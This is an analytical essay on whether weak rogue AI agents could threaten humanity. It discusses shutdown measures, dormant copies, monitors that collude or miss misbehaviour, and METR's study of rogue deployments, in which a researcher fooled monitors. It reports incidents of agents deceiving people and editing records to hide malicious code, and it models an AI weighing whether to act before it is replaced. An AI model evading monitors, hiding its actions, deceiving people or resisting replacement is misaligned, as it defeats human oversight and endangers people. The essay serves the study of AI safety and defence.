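An AI that runs on many computers has no single off switch. Agent Kill Switch, from the software company MuleSoft, blocks the login credentials an agent needs and can stop one request, one agent or a whole company's account. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid licence, which could make stolen chips useless. Existing versions are not yet secure against a determined attacker, and the countries that have the chips would need to agree on the technology.

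*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five things an AI needs to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, electricity, factories and robots. Its proposed response depends on how severe the incident is and whether the AI is deliberately resisting.

| Severity | The AI is resisting people | The loss of control is an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using AIs against it | Automatic off switches, human approval at set points |
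| Middle | Dividing or shutting down networks, denying it computers | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks |
| Highest | Shutting down power and factories | Shutdowns across several countries, cutting links between their infrastructure |

The highest measures could kill a great many people, so leaders would hesitate to use them. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends preparing for a shutdown by protecting supplies of food and medicine and building backup sources of power. Leaders who know people can survive a shutdown are more likely to order one. Such preparation might also deter an AI that was weighing its chances, though not agents too weak to think that far ahead.

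One shutdown may not be enough, because copies can lie dormant on scattered devices until the power returns. If people destroyed 99% of 1,000 dormant copies and the remaining ten doubled every three days, there would be 1,000 again in about 20 days. Lying dormant takes little intelligence, so it is one of the few ways weak agents could frustrate a strong defender.

Governments seem poorly prepared. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at RAND in which officials, former officials and analysts played the US president's security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. The possible responses conflicted because the players would treat the attack as an act of war if China had launched it, but would need China's help to lock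 down networks if rogue AI agents had.

A week later in the scenario, the players learned that rogue agents were responsible and had spread worldwide. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then. The government had no plan and little ability to shut down the affected systems. This is better evidence about governments than about agents, because the scenario assumed that the agents had spread.

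Vermeer, who proposed RAND's study of extinction, also considers last resorts in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025): shutting down the global internet, destroying electronics with a pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the Earth, and releasing specialised AIs to fight the rogue one. Each of these might fail and could do great damage.

### What defending AIs add

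In Karnofsky's argument, a huge population of AIs opposes humanity. If most copies keep working for people, they outnumber the rogue ones. The $200 million a year in METR's fraud example would rent at most about 23,000 A100 chips. Even if each were as fast as an H100, they would make up only 0.14% of the AI chips operating at the end of 2025.

Defenders often have better models too. Developers use their strongest models internally before they release them, and they offer some only to selected customers. A rogue agent outside these companies would probably run on an open-weight model. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, it estimated that the model was three to six months behind the best, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The company had an interest in making the gap look small.

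With a lead of a few months, defenders can find and repair flaws in their software before attackers have a model able to find them. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #190*, reports that a group used ChatGPT to build a complete attack on the Chrome browser in six days, then claimed a $250,000 reward for reporting it. But repairs take time to reach every machine, and some cheap TV boxes may never get them. If the number of vulnerable machines halves every two months, 35% are still vulnerable after three months and 12.5% after six.

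A common reply is that a defender has to cover every weakness, while an attacker needs to find only one. If a network has 500 weak points and its owners have a 99% chance of closing each one, the chance that they close them all is about 0.7%.

This is a good argument about breaking in, but an intruder then has to avoid detection. If each action has a 5% chance of raising the alarm, the chance of completing 100 actions unnoticed is about 0.6%. When the goal is extinction, the defenders have the advantage, because humanity can recover if the attacker misses even one refuge with enough people to start again.

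Engineers can also influence which weaknesses remain. Gruetzemacher draws on work by Vermeer and Heitzenrater, who would base defences on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligence cannot overcome. An attacker would then have to rely on riskier methods, such as persuading people, and weak agents would probably be bad at these. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* adds that such defences, if they worked, would also protect people from openly available models.

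Defending AIs might not oppose the attackers, and might even join them. AI companies mostly monitor their models with their own models, and a monitor that shares the aims of the agents it watches might not report them. Some people expect competing AIs to keep one another in check, as competing companies do. Others reply that the competitors might all be copies of a few models with the same hidden aims. Wiblin (2026) describes a safeguard in which the monitor is shown staged examples of misbehaviour to see whether it reports them. This should work best with weak models, which are less likely to recognise that an example is staged.

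### Rogue agents inside AI companies

The best models and many of the chips are inside AI companies, where rogue agents would have the most to gain. METR's Frontier Risk Report examined whether, in February and March 2026, agents there could have started a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how the companies used them.

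METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a very small rogue deployment. But they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

The agents' likely motive is to appear to complete their tasks, which training rewards. Extra computing power can help them do so. They had the opportunity because agents often inherit the permissions of the employees they work for, and monitoring had gaps. METR knew of no case outside artificial tests in which agents took extreme actions to gain long-term power.

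The agents could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a rogue model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The models would have found this much harder. Rein collected 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for defeating the monitoring, and Anthropic's best models did little better than chance at identifying which were effective.

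Models also had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, and monitors can read it. METR believes the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had been able to read Rein's notes.

To stay hidden, agents would have to make a long series of decisions without a serious mistake. They would need to keep their access, communicate discreetly and leave consistent records. According to Wiblin, Rein estimated that Anthropic would catch a rogue Claude within days, or weeks at most.

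Having more agents helps very little with hiding. Agents do best when they can try something, see whether it worked and try again, but a failed attempt to hide alerts the people they are hiding from. Each additional agent also leaves more records.

Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026) reports that METR expected the risk to grow within months unless companies improved alignment, security and monitoring. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Then AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with real internet access. One agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to help persuade a maintainer to accept it. When somebody noticed the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. AISI had not previously seen such clear autonomy and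 deception in the real world without specifically prompting for them.

These incidents suggest that agents have become bolder and more deceptive, but not that they can survive an investigation. Once OpenAI searched for the July agents' message board, it found nearly all of the agents. All these agents ran on some of the strongest models available, and weaker agents would presumably hide less well.

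METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the most serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Few people can do this work, and Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers.

### Would the weakest sufficient AI come first?

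Suppose that AI keeps improving until some system could cause extinction in spite of all this opposition. An argument made in 2022 concludes that the first such system would be only just capable of it. The argument borrows an idea about evolution, that humans are nearly the dumbest creatures that could build a technological civilisation. The first species able to build one did so before evolution had produced anything much cleverer. For AI, the argument needs three premises:

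1. More capable AIs are harder to build, so weaker ones come first.
2. Capability rises in small steps, so the first AI above the threshold is only slightly above it.
3. This AI acts before people build a much stronger one.

The "flash crash" of May 2010 offers some support for the idea that weak AIs would get the chance first. Fairly simple trading programs helped wipe roughly a trillion dollars off the value of American shares within minutes, long before anyone had built a brilliant AI trader. Shares recovered most of the loss the same day, though, and the disruption was nowhere near extinction.

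Even if all three premises hold, they show only that the first AI able to kill everyone would be close to the threshold, not that the threshold is low. The least capable AI that could do it might still be far more intelligent than any person.

Critics of the second premise point out that AI developers often take large steps. GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and nobody first trained a model 90% as large as GPT-3. Developers now release models more often, but particular abilities can still improve suddenly. In Palisade's tests, the success rate at leaving a working copy rose about fivefold between two versions of Claude released three months apart.

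The third premise requires the weak AI to act quickly. If an AI needs a year to carry out its plan, and a stronger one that arrives six months later needs only a month, the stronger one finishes five months earlier. This is a serious problem for weak agents because most of the methods they might use are slow. Producing enough greenhouse gas or building a self-sufficient robot economy would take years.

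An AI might also wait until it was more capable, but an early AI with aims its developers didn't intend could not rely on its successors to share them. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* points out that to make them do so, it would have to solve the alignment problem in secret, and that it might decide to flee instead. Suppose that waiting would raise its chance of success from 60% to 90%, but with a 40% risk that a model with different aims replaced it first. Waiting would then give it only a 54% chance overall, so it would do better to act now. An early attempt would also be better for people, because an off switch is more likely to work against an early AI than against a superintelligence.

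Another objection is that an AI able to kill everyone could also improve itself, because improving an AI takes the skill of a good AI researcher and killing everyone takes more. Events in 2026 support this ordering. In November, METR estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. So AI is already speeding up AI research, while no published test suggests that any current model could kill everyone.

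But self-improvement can require many chips. An A100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 1.25 × 10^14 operations per second, so the 11,000 to 23,000 A100s in METR's fraud example would take one to two and a half years to perform 10^26 operations. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train, according to Jared Kaplan of Anthropic. Unless rogue agents outside the AI companies found a method that needed much less computing power, their quickest way to improve would be to download the next open-weight model. Agents inside a company might have far more computing power.

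### If much stronger AI follows within months

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, sees superintelligence as the decisive danger. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that AI is unlikely to stay near human level for long. Within a year, AI went from never beating even the weakest professionals at the board game Go to never losing to the strongest. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips. AIs could also help redesign themselves.

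MIRI describes a superintelligence as at least comparable to a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than people, fast enough to do nearly 200 years of thinking every week. Such an AI would hide its intentions until it could win, and it could prepare many attacks at once, only one of which would have to work. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

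If MIRI is right, the minimum intelligence needed for extinction has little practical importance. Weak agents that could kill everyone in five years hardly matter if a superintelligence will exist in one year and would kill people even if they had defeated the weak agents.

Critics in the online discussion of *The Problem* objected that AI took years to go from first playing chess or writing code to doing so far better than people. One reply cited research by AI Impacts suggesting that AI typically crosses the range of human ability within ten years, and often within a few. A critic thought a three-year period of roughly human-level AI would make a takeover look about a third as likely, partly because the world would have those AIs' help.

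One of MIRI's defenders answered by comparing AI to a dragon that people raise from a young age. However long they spend raising it, what they learn while it is small must still hold the first time it is strong enough to burn down their city. A critic replied that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a change of circumstances isn't enough to predict failure. The critic argued that MIRI would have to explain which differences between weak and strong AI matter and why.

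*Slopworld 2035* presents the opposite fear, that AI will stay mediocre but spread everywhere through hype and greed, leading to nuclear war. The story is not meant as a forecast. AI's progress in 2026 is strong evidence against it staying mediocre. RAND also found no plausible way for nuclear war to cause extinction, so the story is a better warning about catastrophe than about extinction.

It is also hard for weak, widespread AIs to become dangerous before stronger ones exist, because the leading models have already passed each level of ability by the time open-weight models reach it. If DeepSeek's estimate still holds, anyone will be able to download a model as good as today's best within three to six months. But if the leading models are improving at twice their former pace, by then they will have advanced as much as they used to in six to twelve months.

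If people control those stronger models, weak agents will face opponents with better models and far more chips. If not, the stronger models will be the greater danger, as MIRI argues.

Weak agents would matter more if governments stopped the development of stronger ones. MIRI wants an off switch for the development of the most advanced AI, and a halt until scientists agree that people can build superintelligence without destroying themselves. Existing models would remain, and new chips could run more copies of them. MIRI's plan would limit this by tracking the chips and confining advanced AI work to a few monitored sites, but it could not recall open-weight models that people had already downloaded.
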